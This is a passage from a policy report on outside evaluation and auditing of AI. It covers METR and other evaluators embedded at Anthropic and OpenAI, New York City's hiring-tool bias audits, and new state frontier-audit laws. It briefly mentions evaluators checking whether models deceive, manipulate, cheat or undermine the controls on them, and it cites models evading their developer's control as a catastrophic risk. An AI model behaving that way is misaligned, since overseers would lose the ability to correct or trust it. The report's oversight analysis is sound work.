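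That difference matters for a safety decision. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had been blunter in May about the previous risk report, in which Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) did not think that report adequately supported its conclusion.

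Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that the arrangement is still no real check because METR isn't independent enough and has too few people, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. On independence, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre where some of those employees also have desks. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

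METR says on its website that it is funded by donations, and its conflict-of-interest policy requires it to disclose any conflicts it can't remove. Its published disagreements with Anthropic are better evidence of independence, since an evaluator captured by the company could easily have approved both risk reports. But they don't answer the objection that METR lacks the legal authority of a bank supervisor. It works at Anthropic only as long as the company allows, and it can't order the company to change anything.

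### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Amodei's pledge on 12 September by promising the same employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and writes its own report, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

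Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms under which outside evaluators work. Transluce will spend six weeks from early December assessing how well OpenAI's internal tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating by its models. Its staff can use a few models, including at least one reserved for internal use, and read their raw chains of thought. They can also see selected tests, many transcripts and the company's written safety arguments.

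OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. If the two sides disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI pays for computing power, equipment and office space, but doesn't pay Transluce or its staff.

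The most important restriction is that Transluce can't publish any results about models that only OpenAI uses, although it can examine at least one of them. The committee gets the full report, while everyone else gets only the findings about released models, with confidential material removed. This may not matter to a buyer, who can only buy released models. But if Apollo Research is right that some of the most severe risks arise during internal use, the public won't see Transluce's findings about the models that may pose those risks.

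Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer pilot, in which six staff work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine the methods meant to align or control them. They will look at training, testing and internal use, and OpenAI has agreed that they may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. Apollo Research calls these rights "meta-transparency". They at least let readers check whether an evaluator who found nothing was allowed to look.

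OpenAI's pilot does not deliver what Altman promised. Transluce states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than the pledge. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to run the pilot, but he thought the company appeared to be retreating from its stronger promise. OpenAI presents the pilot as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. That pledge is much weaker than Altman's, so the pilot may well fulfill it.

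Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 that would involve broader and deeper access, although they have not settled the details.

### The dispute over talking to METR

Evaluators who work inside a company depend on its employees to be frank with them, and a dispute at OpenAI may make this harder. In October 2026, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

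The three researchers reject that account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

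Outsiders can't tell from this who is right, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule while talking to an approved evaluator, and a company can apply such a rule unfairly to a critic. Either way, other employees now have reason to wonder what they can safely tell METR. OpenAI's protocols for the November pilot include a section on discussions with employees, and clear rules there would protect employees as well as the company's secrets.

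### What companies do with the findings

Better access is of limited use if companies ignore what evaluators find. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard University's Belfer Center in November 2026, attempts to count how often they respond. It looks for public evidence that companies or governments have acted on outside findings about frontier models.

The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. These contained 1,120 distinct findings. Many were neutral or reassuring, or concerned no particular company, so the researchers kept only adverse results from actual tests of an identifiable model or developer. They also required that the problem could be a credible safety hazard under the frontier companies' own published frameworks. This left 211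 findings, of which 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance.

For each of the 179 findings, they looked for a company response that was specific, proportionate to the problem and public. It had to be an actual mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company had to attribute it explicitly. They found such a response for 25 findings and none for the other 154 (86.0%).

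Suppose a university team reports a way to make a company's chatbot give dangerous instructions. A reply that the company takes safety seriously and is always improving its safeguards doesn't count. If the company builds a new filter that blocks the attack, that counts only if it announces the filter and says it was built in response to the report.

The study therefore can't show that companies ignored 86% of serious findings. A company may fix a flaw quietly to avoid alerting attackers to it, or because its lawyers dislike admitting faults. It may fix the flaw in its next model without mentioning the report, or have good reasons to think the finding is wrong. Companies also had little time to respond to reports published in the summer of 2026 before the study came out. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 problems, the share left unfixed would be 43%, but the study's figure would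 still be 86%.

The coding could also be too generous, since a company can announce a specific mitigation without fixing the problem. Some of the 25 documented responses may therefore not be fixes, and outsiders would need a second test to find out.

Brundage and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems in models that the developers then dealt with before release. This is direct evidence that some fixes happen, though under favourable conditions, since the developers had invited the testers, heard about the problems in private and could fix them before any customer was affected. A company has less reason to hurry when an academic publishes a criticism of a model already on sale.

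The government cases are also a poor guide to how often companies respond. Governments rarely publish much about their tests, so outsiders hear about some successes but don't know how many findings developers rejected. The cases show that companies sometimes act on outside findings. This is compatible with the Belfer Center paper, which concludes only that there is limited public evidence that developers respond consistently, in a way that others can attribute and verify.

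A buyer or insurer who reads that a model has a serious flaw needs to know whether the flaw is still there. In most cases they can't learn this from the public record, so they can't distinguish a company that fixed the problem within a week from one that never read the report.

Governments did not fill the gap. The researchers found some sign that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), but only one case involved binding action. After comparing AI with food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, they concluded that it needs formal procedures for responding to a finding, fixing the problem, verifying the fix and following up.

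A modest version of this already exists. In October 2025, METR published its recommendations about OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, and described what OpenAI did in response.

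## New York City's audits of hiring software

Frontier developers can mostly choose whether to let outsiders examine their systems, but since July 2023 employers in New York City have had to have some of their hiring software audited. New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars them from using this software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and it requires them to publish a summary of the results. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) calls it the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. The law has been in force long enough to show what an audit mandate produces in practice, and the results so far are poor.

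### Which tools and employers it covers

The law applies to automated employment decision tools. These use machine learning, statistical modelling or similar methods to produce a simplified output, such as a score or ranking, that an employer uses to screen people for a job or promotion. Spreadsheets, calculators and junk email filters don't count, nor does software that only transcribes a video interview, according to the city's rule in ETO AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*.

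The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, interpreted this phrase narrowly after two rounds of proposals and public hearings. An employer needs an audit only if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means.

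Suppose two companies buy the same program for scoring CVs. One interviews whoever scores highest. The other weights the score at 30%, a work sample at 40% and references at 30%. Only the first company needs an audit, although the same software scores applicants to both. Each company decides for itself whether it needs an audit, and the law provides no formal way to challenge its decision.

Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) quotes a critic of the law who said that many employers were claiming an exemption because a human had some involvement in hiring. Under DCWP's rule, that involvement doesn't exempt an employer if the software's score still counts for more than any other factor.

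The law makes employers and employment agencies, rather than software vendors, responsible for getting an audit. Wright and colleagues point out that most employers lease these tools from vendors, and that the city can't regulate vendors based elsewhere. An employer may therefore have to commission an audit of a model even though neither the employer nor the auditor can see its code or training data.

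### What the auditor computes

The auditor can't have been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool. According to LexBlog's summary of the rule, the auditor also can't work for the employer or have a significant financial interest in the tool. These conditions resemble the usual ones for third-party auditors, but the employer still chooses and hires the auditor.

The main calculation is each group's impact ratio, which is its selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool selects 50 of the men and 30 of the women, the selection rates are 0.50 and 0.30. The impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60 for women and 1 for men. The auditor does the same for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations of race and sex, such as Black women.

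Some tools give scores without selecting anyone. For these, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample.

US federal agencies interpret such ratios using a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. They generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages one group, whether or not anyone intended it. The 0.60 in the example would therefore be a warning sign, but it wouldn't settle a discrimination case, because the rule isn't the legal standard.

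New York's Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. It allows an employer to publish a ratio of 0.60, or even 0.10, and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The law's designers hoped that publicity would be enough, because applicants would avoid bad tools and employers would look for fairer ones.

The published summary must give the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the selection or scoring rates, and the impact ratios. Paul Hastings' *The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection Issues Final Rules* notes that the summary must also give the number of people assessed whose group is unknown. Employers must separately tell applicants that they use such a tool. Breaking the law can cost $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

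### What the ratio leaves out

The impact ratio does not measure whether the tool picks good employees. A program that chose applicants at random would be useless, but its ratio would be close to 1 in a large sample. Another program might have a ratio of 0.70 because it tests a skill the job requires and applicants in one group are less likely to have that skill. Before the rule was final, a comment in DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* warned that nobody can judge bias without asking whether the scores are valid, and that a simple ratio was likely to mislead.

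Courts and agencies do consider validity. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* explains that an employer whose AI tool has a discriminatory effect may be liable unless it can show that the tool is job-related and necessary for the business, and that no less discriminatory practice would meet the same need. A Local Law 144 audit doesn't have to address any of these requirements, or cover age or disability.

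Even as a measure of unequal selection, the impact ratio can miss large differences. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They criticize the audits for relying on metrics that don't match how employers use the tools. One such metric compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The audit would report an impact ratio of 1, which means perfect equality. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, of whom 16 are men and four are women, the ratio for getting an interview is 0.04 / 0.16 = 0.25.

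Missing data can also hide a problem. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.84, and rejects another 40 applicants who didn't state their sex. In the worst case, all 40 were women and the true ratio is 0.60. The real figure would probably be somewhere in between. But Gerchick and colleagues found that many audited tools could violate the four-fifths rule once applicants with missing data were taken into account.

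CIO Dive reports that an auditor may leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as the summary justifies the omission and gives the group's numbers and selection rate. The exception has a statistical basis, since a ratio based on six people is unreliable, but the audit may then not show whether the software disadvantages the smallest minorities.

The rules leave many other decisions to the auditor. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that these include how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two competent auditors could therefore examine the same tool quite differently and both comply with the rules.

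### Searching employers' websites

About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues sent 155 student investigators to look for audits as a job seeker would. They checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

The study can't show how many of the 95% of employers with no posted audit were breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, or may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that its tool is out of scope. It may never have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It may have done the audit, disliked the result and kept it private, or posted the report somewhere the students didn't look. Only some of these are violations, and an outsider can't tell which applies. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which researchers can count the employers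 that comply but not those that don't.

The published results are hard to interpret for the same reason. The students found 13 distinct audit reports, in which 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. Most hiring tools may treat the groups about equally, or employers with bad ratios may have decided that the law didn't apply to them. The 96% figure is also inflated if it includes the most-selected group in each comparison, whose ratio is always 1.

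Employers have a financial reason not to publish audit results. At the highest daily rate, penalties for one continuing violation total $547,500 a year, and a discrimination suit can cost much more. An employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.60 complies with the city's law but may give evidence to people who want to sue it.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for much longer, for hundreds of hours over more than a year, and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one, although more than 98% of those companies use applicant tracking software, according to an industry report. The law doesn't cover all such software, so that comparison exaggerates the gap, but probably not by enough to explain it. The city keeps no central register, and some employers replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, so only people who had saved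 the old version could check whether a tool was improving.

### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how DCWP enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) quotes the review's conclusion that enforcement was "ineffective".

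DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received hardly any. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint process by calling 311, the city's general helpline, and 75% of their calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

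A perfect helpline might not have changed much, because rejected applicants usually can't tell that software screened them out unless the employer sends the required notice. Employers that ignore the law are unlikely to send one, so they are the least likely to attract complaints.

DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. DCWP had made little use of its own investigation procedures or of the city's technology office, which was available to help.

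These 17 potential violations have not been proven. Researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had already identified all 32 companies in the sample as having published audits, so the Comptroller's count does not cover employers that published none. Companies that publish audits are probably among the more careful employers.

The city accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised clearer complaint instructions, better tracking, more technical help and closer reviews of audits. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. DCWP cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it had barely looked for any.

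### Changes in 2026

WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert to the law firm's clients, reports that DCWP now has a bigger budget, more staff, a new research division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. It lists algorithmic decisions among his early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasizes enforcing existing laws. However, most of the initiatives WilmerHale names concern prices, subscriptions and customer service, so tougher enforcement of the hiring law is still mostly a prospect.

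The audit duty itself appears largely unchanged. In August, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) still described the original requirements. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees, which may lead to changes later.

### Whether the mandate failed or its design did

One reading of this record is that compulsory AI audits don't work. The law produced few audits, and Wright and colleagues concluded that nobody could tell whether it had reduced discrimination. Early news stories said that companies would have to prove their software wasn't racist or sexist, which the audits can't show, so the law may have given some tools false credibility. Connecticut also seems to have lost interest in audits. Cunningham and Witt report that its new law, which takes effect in October 2027, draws on New York's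 but requires notices to applicants instead of audits.

The other reading is that the problems come from particular choices in New York's law. Employers decide whether the law covers them, no register lists who has complied, and enforcement depends on complaints from people who rarely know they have grounds to complain. An audit mandate doesn't need any of these features. A public company in the United States can't avoid a financial audit by describing its accounts differently, and newer audit mandates for frontier developers are clearer about who must comply.

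The second reading fits the evidence better, but a wider definition and active enforcement wouldn't fix the audits. They would produce many more impact ratios that still leave out some applicants and don't measure job performance. The city would also need a better criterion for the audits and a way to make vendors open their systems to auditors.

A more political version of the first reading is harder to dismiss. Lobbying may weaken every audit mandate before it takes effect, in which case it matters little that a stronger one would work. Gerchick and colleagues cite research showing that industry lobbying helped shape the New York law's definition of the tools it covers, but one city's experience can't show whether the same happens elsewhere. New York could at least test the narrower question of enforcement by asking a random sample of employers that publish nothing to show what software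 they use and how much weight they give it.

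## Audit requirements for frontier developers in the United States

Illinois has passed the first US law that requires frontier developers to hire outside auditors. It passed the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The law is clearer than New York City's about who needs an audit, but it lets developers write most of the standard that auditors will hold them to. Connecticut and California are instead trying systems in which the state approves private bodies to do the checking and companies can choose whether to use them.

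### Which developers need an audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Developers of such models must be audited if they and their affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A small lab therefore needs an audit if it is owned by a large company. An independent lab with little revenue is exempt, even if it has spent billions on training.

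These thresholds are harder to dispute than New York City's, which depend on how much weight an employer gives to a score. From January 2027, large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency. The agency will publish a list of the companies that have filed, so a journalist or competitor can notice if one is missing. A company that doesn't file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day.

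The Act covers only catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, the incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that gave bad medical advice to thousands of people, one at a time, would fall outside this definition however much harm it did in total.

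### What the auditor checks

From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights, and manages risks from models that only its own staff use. The developer must also hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

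Lawyers describe the scope of this audit differently. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describe an audit of compliance with the whole Act. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) limits it to the section on frameworks, and the statute supports this reading. That section also covers the reports a developer publishes with each new model and the summaries of internal risks it sends to the state. It doesn't cover the duties to report serious incidents within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers, so a developer could report an incident late and still get a clean audit.

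The Act sets no maximum level of risk and no test that a model must pass, which matters more than the narrower scope. The developer chooses its own thresholds, so the auditor mostly checks whether the developer kept its own promises, and tests safety only as far as those promises require.

Suppose two developers worry that their models could help someone make a biological weapon. The first promises to give outside experts 12 weeks with every new model but gives them eight. The second promises only that its staff will consider the results of appropriate tests, and they spend an afternoon doing so. The auditor would have to report the first developer's lapse if it was material, but could find that the second had complied fully. Someone who read only the audit summaries might well wrongly conclude that the second developer was more trustworthy.

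Cooley expects these audits to verify that safeguards work. That could happen if a developer promised a measurable result in its framework, such as a filter that blocks 99% of dangerous requests, because the auditor would then have to check the figure. But the Act doesn't require developers to promise a figure, and most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored were vague.

Audits could go further because the section being audited also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer's system card claims that a model falls short of some weapons threshold, an auditor who reads the section literally would have to check whether the evidence supports the claim. The Act exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so the auditor would only need to find the developer's judgement reasonable, even if they disagreed with it. This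 reading is plausible, but no auditor has yet had occasion to use it.

Even a narrow compliance audit improves on California's transparency law, which doesn't require an outsider to look for violations. Illinois will require an outside auditor with access to internal records to look for them every year. A developer can still make the audit easier to pass by weakening its framework, but it must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

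### Access, independence and redactions

The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The developer can require auditors to work on its premises and can restrict their notes and copies. The Act doesn't mention querying the model or interviewing staff. An auditor could argue that both are necessary, and a developer could reply that documents are enough to check compliance. An audit based only on documents would struggle to reach even level 1 of the four assurance levels Brundage and colleagues proposed.

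The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the audit's result. These rules are sensible, but they don't stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year.

The Act is also vague about who is qualified to do the audit. An auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier AI safety, but doesn't need a licence or accreditation. Audits must follow generally accepted auditing standards, which exist for company accounts but not yet for frontier AI. The auditor must also assess the developer's "internal controls", which the Act doesn't otherwise define, as DLA Piper notes. The report must name the people involved, disclose their conflicts of interest, and describe their methods and the information they reviewed,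 so readers will at least be able to judge the auditor.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer makes the redactions itself and can remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must explain the reasons as far as those concerns allow. The redacted copy may contain little of the important evidence, since most of the best evidence in METR's report on Anthropic was blacked out.

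DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. But the Act exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from freedom of information requests, which suggests its drafters expected the state to have some. The developer must keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. The attorney general could probably demand it in a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to sue, and the strongest grounds might be in the redacted passages.

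The Act sets deadlines for hiring an auditor and for publishing the report once the developer has it, but not for finishing the audit. The public may therefore have to wait until late 2028 or later for the first results.

### What a bad audit costs

A developer that doesn't get an audit, breaks its own framework or makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act. A bad audit may document a violation, but it isn't a violation in itself.

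An audit cost of $3 million is about 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company that the audit duty covers, and trivial for the largest. The indirect costs could be higher. Cooley warns developers that audit reports may become roadmaps for regulators and evidence in lawsuits. For the public, those uses are much of the reason to have audits, but they also give developers another motive to make few commitments and redact heavily. Levi and colleagues suggest that companies consider a trial audit before 2028 to find and fix problems before they have to publish anything. That would be good for safety, although outsiders would never learn about the problems.

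### Connecticut's approved verifiers

Connecticut has chosen a model that uses independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are private bodies that a state approves or licenses to check AI systems or their developers. The IVO writes the detailed standards and does the checking, while the state decides whether those standards are good enough and can withdraw its approval. A large part of the model's appeal is that specialists can update a test much faster than a legislature can amend a law.

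The pilot is part of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Consumer Protection, Cannabis, Data Privacy, Fire Inspections, Criminal Mischief* (2026). It runs from 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031 and allows the state's consumer protection department to approve up to five IVOs. An applicant must list the harms it wants to prevent. For each risk, it must propose an acceptable level, a way to measure the risk, a target and a method for checking that verified models continue to meet the target.

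The hospital that wanted software to read emergency head scans could benefit from such a scheme. An IVO might propose that verified software miss fewer than 3 in 100 bleeds, measured every six months at hospitals that supplied no training data. The department would decide whether to approve the IVO with that target. A vendor could then volunteer to have its software checked, and would need another assessment if it materially changed the training data or the intended use. The hospital would get a tested claim about missed bleeds, which an Illinois audit would not provide.

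The vendor would gain a little legal protection. If a patient sued over a missed bleed, the vendor could show the court that an approved IVO had verified its software. It couldn't use the verification in any case brought by the state, or in a case about leaked medical records, because that harm is outside the approved scope. It would also lose this protection if it had acted recklessly, misled the IVO or ignored a correction the IVO required. The court would still decide for itself whether the vendor was at fault.

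According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning the Department of Consumer Protection's Recommendations Regarding Various Statutes* (2026), this pilot replaced an earlier version that was meant to ensure compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy. The new focus on preventing harm makes the scheme more useful to buyers. The state can withdraw an IVO's approval if a model it verified causes the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to prevent and the case exposes a serious flaw in the IVO's methods. This gives IVOs some reason to care what happens after they verify a model.

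IVOs may compete for customers by proposing lax targets. The department is supposed to stop this, but the law gives it the job "within available appropriations", so it may not have the money to hire people who can tell a demanding target from an easy one. The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it begins. By then it may know how many companies volunteered, but it will have little evidence about whether verified models cause less harm.

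### California removes the legal reward

An earlier version of California's SB 813 would have given developers a strong incentive to have their AI models certified (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify models, and courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. A person injured by the model could still have won, but only by overcoming that presumption. A later version dropped the presumption and proposed a state commission on AI standards, which lawmakers then dropped as well.

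The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), is far more modest. California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can apply to become IVOs, what criteria they must meet, and when they should lose the designation. It must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. No company has to use an IVO. IVOs can accept payment from the companies they assess, at market rates that don't depend on the result. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under one of the identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

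Governor Gavin Newsom approved California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) lists final votes of 67 to 6 in the Assembly and 39 to 0 in the Senate. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls it a voluntary, flexible framework that takes effect on 1 January, though independent verification organizations (IVOs) may have to wait until 2028 for the criteria.

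The legal reward in the original plan would have given developers a reason to pay for an assessment they might fail. It would also have given them good reason to seek out the most lenient certifier, and the harm from a bad certificate would have fallen partly on the people their models injured. California did not adopt the reward, which avoided that problem but left developers with little reason to pay for an assessment.

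The law also does little to inform the public. Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods, its funding and any changes to its application, but it doesn't have to disclose which companies it assessed or what it found.

AB 1405, a companion bill that Newsom signed on the same day according to CIO Dive, regulates the wider AI auditing profession. CalMatters reports that the bill gives the state until 1 January 2029 to set up a public register of AI auditors. From that date, it bans unregistered people from selling or conducting audits of the controls, processes or systems that an AI developer or user needs to comply with state law. The public will be able to report misconduct by registered auditors. The register would help a buyer find out whether an auditor exists and has a record of complaints, but registration is weaker evidence of competence than accreditation.

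### Virginia's study and the state laws compared

Virginia considered going further with a bill that would originally have required every IVO in the state to get a licence from the state's information technology agency (Virginia General Assembly, 2026). Legislators replaced this requirement with a study. *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (Virginia General Assembly, 2026) requires the commission to evaluate whether an IVO framework is feasible and what effects it would have. Virginia General Assembly documents list the availability of measurable risk metrics among the questions, and BillTrack50 adds that the commission will consider licensing if it favours the framework. The commission's report is due by 1 November 2026, according to PRIA.

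Fathom (2026), which promotes the IVO model, celebrated Virginia as the first state to advance the model through legislation. That is narrowly true, but the Act places no duties on AI developers.

| State | Must developers take part? | Who approves the assessor? | Who writes the standard? | When does checking start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Yes, above $500 million in revenue | Nobody; the developer chooses | Mostly the developer, through its framework | January 2028 |
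| Connecticut | No | Consumer protection department | The IVO, with state approval | October 2027 at the earliest |
| California | No | Government Operations Agency | The agency identifies standards; IVOs propose methods | After the agency sets criteria, due by January 2028 |
| Virginia | No | Under study | Under study | No date |

Illinois can require developers to undergo audits but has no control over who audits them, while Connecticut and California will vet assessors but can't require anyone to use them. A stronger law would require developers to undergo audits by vetted assessors.

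### The White House accord and a federal draft

DLA Piper reports that two members of Congress, one from each party, have released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, the federal government would license and oversee independent verification organizations (IVOs), and large frontier developers would have to hire them for audits. In July 2026 the proposal was still a draft for comment.

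Illinois has prepared for a federal law by letting its agency designate federal rules that are at least as strict as the state's. A developer that follows the designated rules counts as complying with the Illinois Act to that extent, but breaking them also violates the Act. To qualify, the federal rules must require audits of both catastrophic risk assessments and incident reporting, although Illinois's own audit doesn't cover incident reporting. Congress could also override state audit requirements without replacing them. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois passed its law even though the Trump administration strongly opposed any state regulation of AI developers.

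The companies' pledge in the White House Accord of 29 September 2026 should produce results sooner than the Illinois duty. Under the schedule agreed in December, companies must hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, a year before that duty begins. Standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The deadline for hiring auditors therefore falls a month before the deadline for the standards. This could work well if the auditors help to expose gaps in the drafts, or badly if companies choose firms that favour undemanding standards. The accord also doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor or when an audit must finish, so a company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract with almost anyone.

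### Are audits premature?

Opponents of audit laws argue that AI auditing isn't ready. At a hearing on AB 1405, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because the field lacks objective standards and ways to judge an auditor's quality, according to Citizen Portal. She warned that a register without clear standards would encourage questionable audits and breed distrust. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition supported the bill as a good first step and compared AI audits to the audited accounts businesses depend on.

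Bennett represents companies that would have to pay for audits, but New York City's uninformative bias audits support her warning. The comparison between AI audits and audits of company accounts also has limits. Accountants have agreed rules about what counts as revenue, but there is no agreement about how much risk of a catastrophe is acceptable, and an auditor can't supply one.

Her argument is a better case for writing standards quickly than for waiting. California has given itself until 2028 to set criteria for IVOs and until 2029 to open the register. If lawmakers waited for the standards to mature, few people would have a reason to develop them, since developers can already choose their evaluators and negotiate the terms.

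Cost to developers is a weaker objection, at least in Illinois. A $1 million audit, at the low end of Brundage and colleagues' guess for their second assurance level, would be at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer the Illinois duty covers. Staff time would add to this, but developers can reuse their system cards for many of the reporting requirements, and the laws in Illinois, California and New York are otherwise very similar.

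A shortage of auditors could be a bigger problem. METR needed the equivalent of two and a half people for eleven weeks to answer one question about Anthropic. If each of the ten topics in an Illinois framework took as much work, one audit would take one person more than five years, and auditing ten developers every year would require over 50 people. This estimate is probably too high, because most topics should be easier than METR's. But the field has only a few hundred specialists, and they already have other work.

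## Management-system certificates: ISO/IEC 42001, SOC 2 and AIUC-1

The Illinois audit duty will apply to only a few very large developers. Most organisations that buy AI also deal with smaller vendors, and often ask them for a certificate or report from a private auditor. The market for these documents has published standards, trained auditors and bodies that check the auditors, all of which frontier auditing still lacks. But the two most established, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a SOC 2 report, mostly cover how a company runs itself. A newer scheme, AIUC-1, adds tests of what the product does.

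### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

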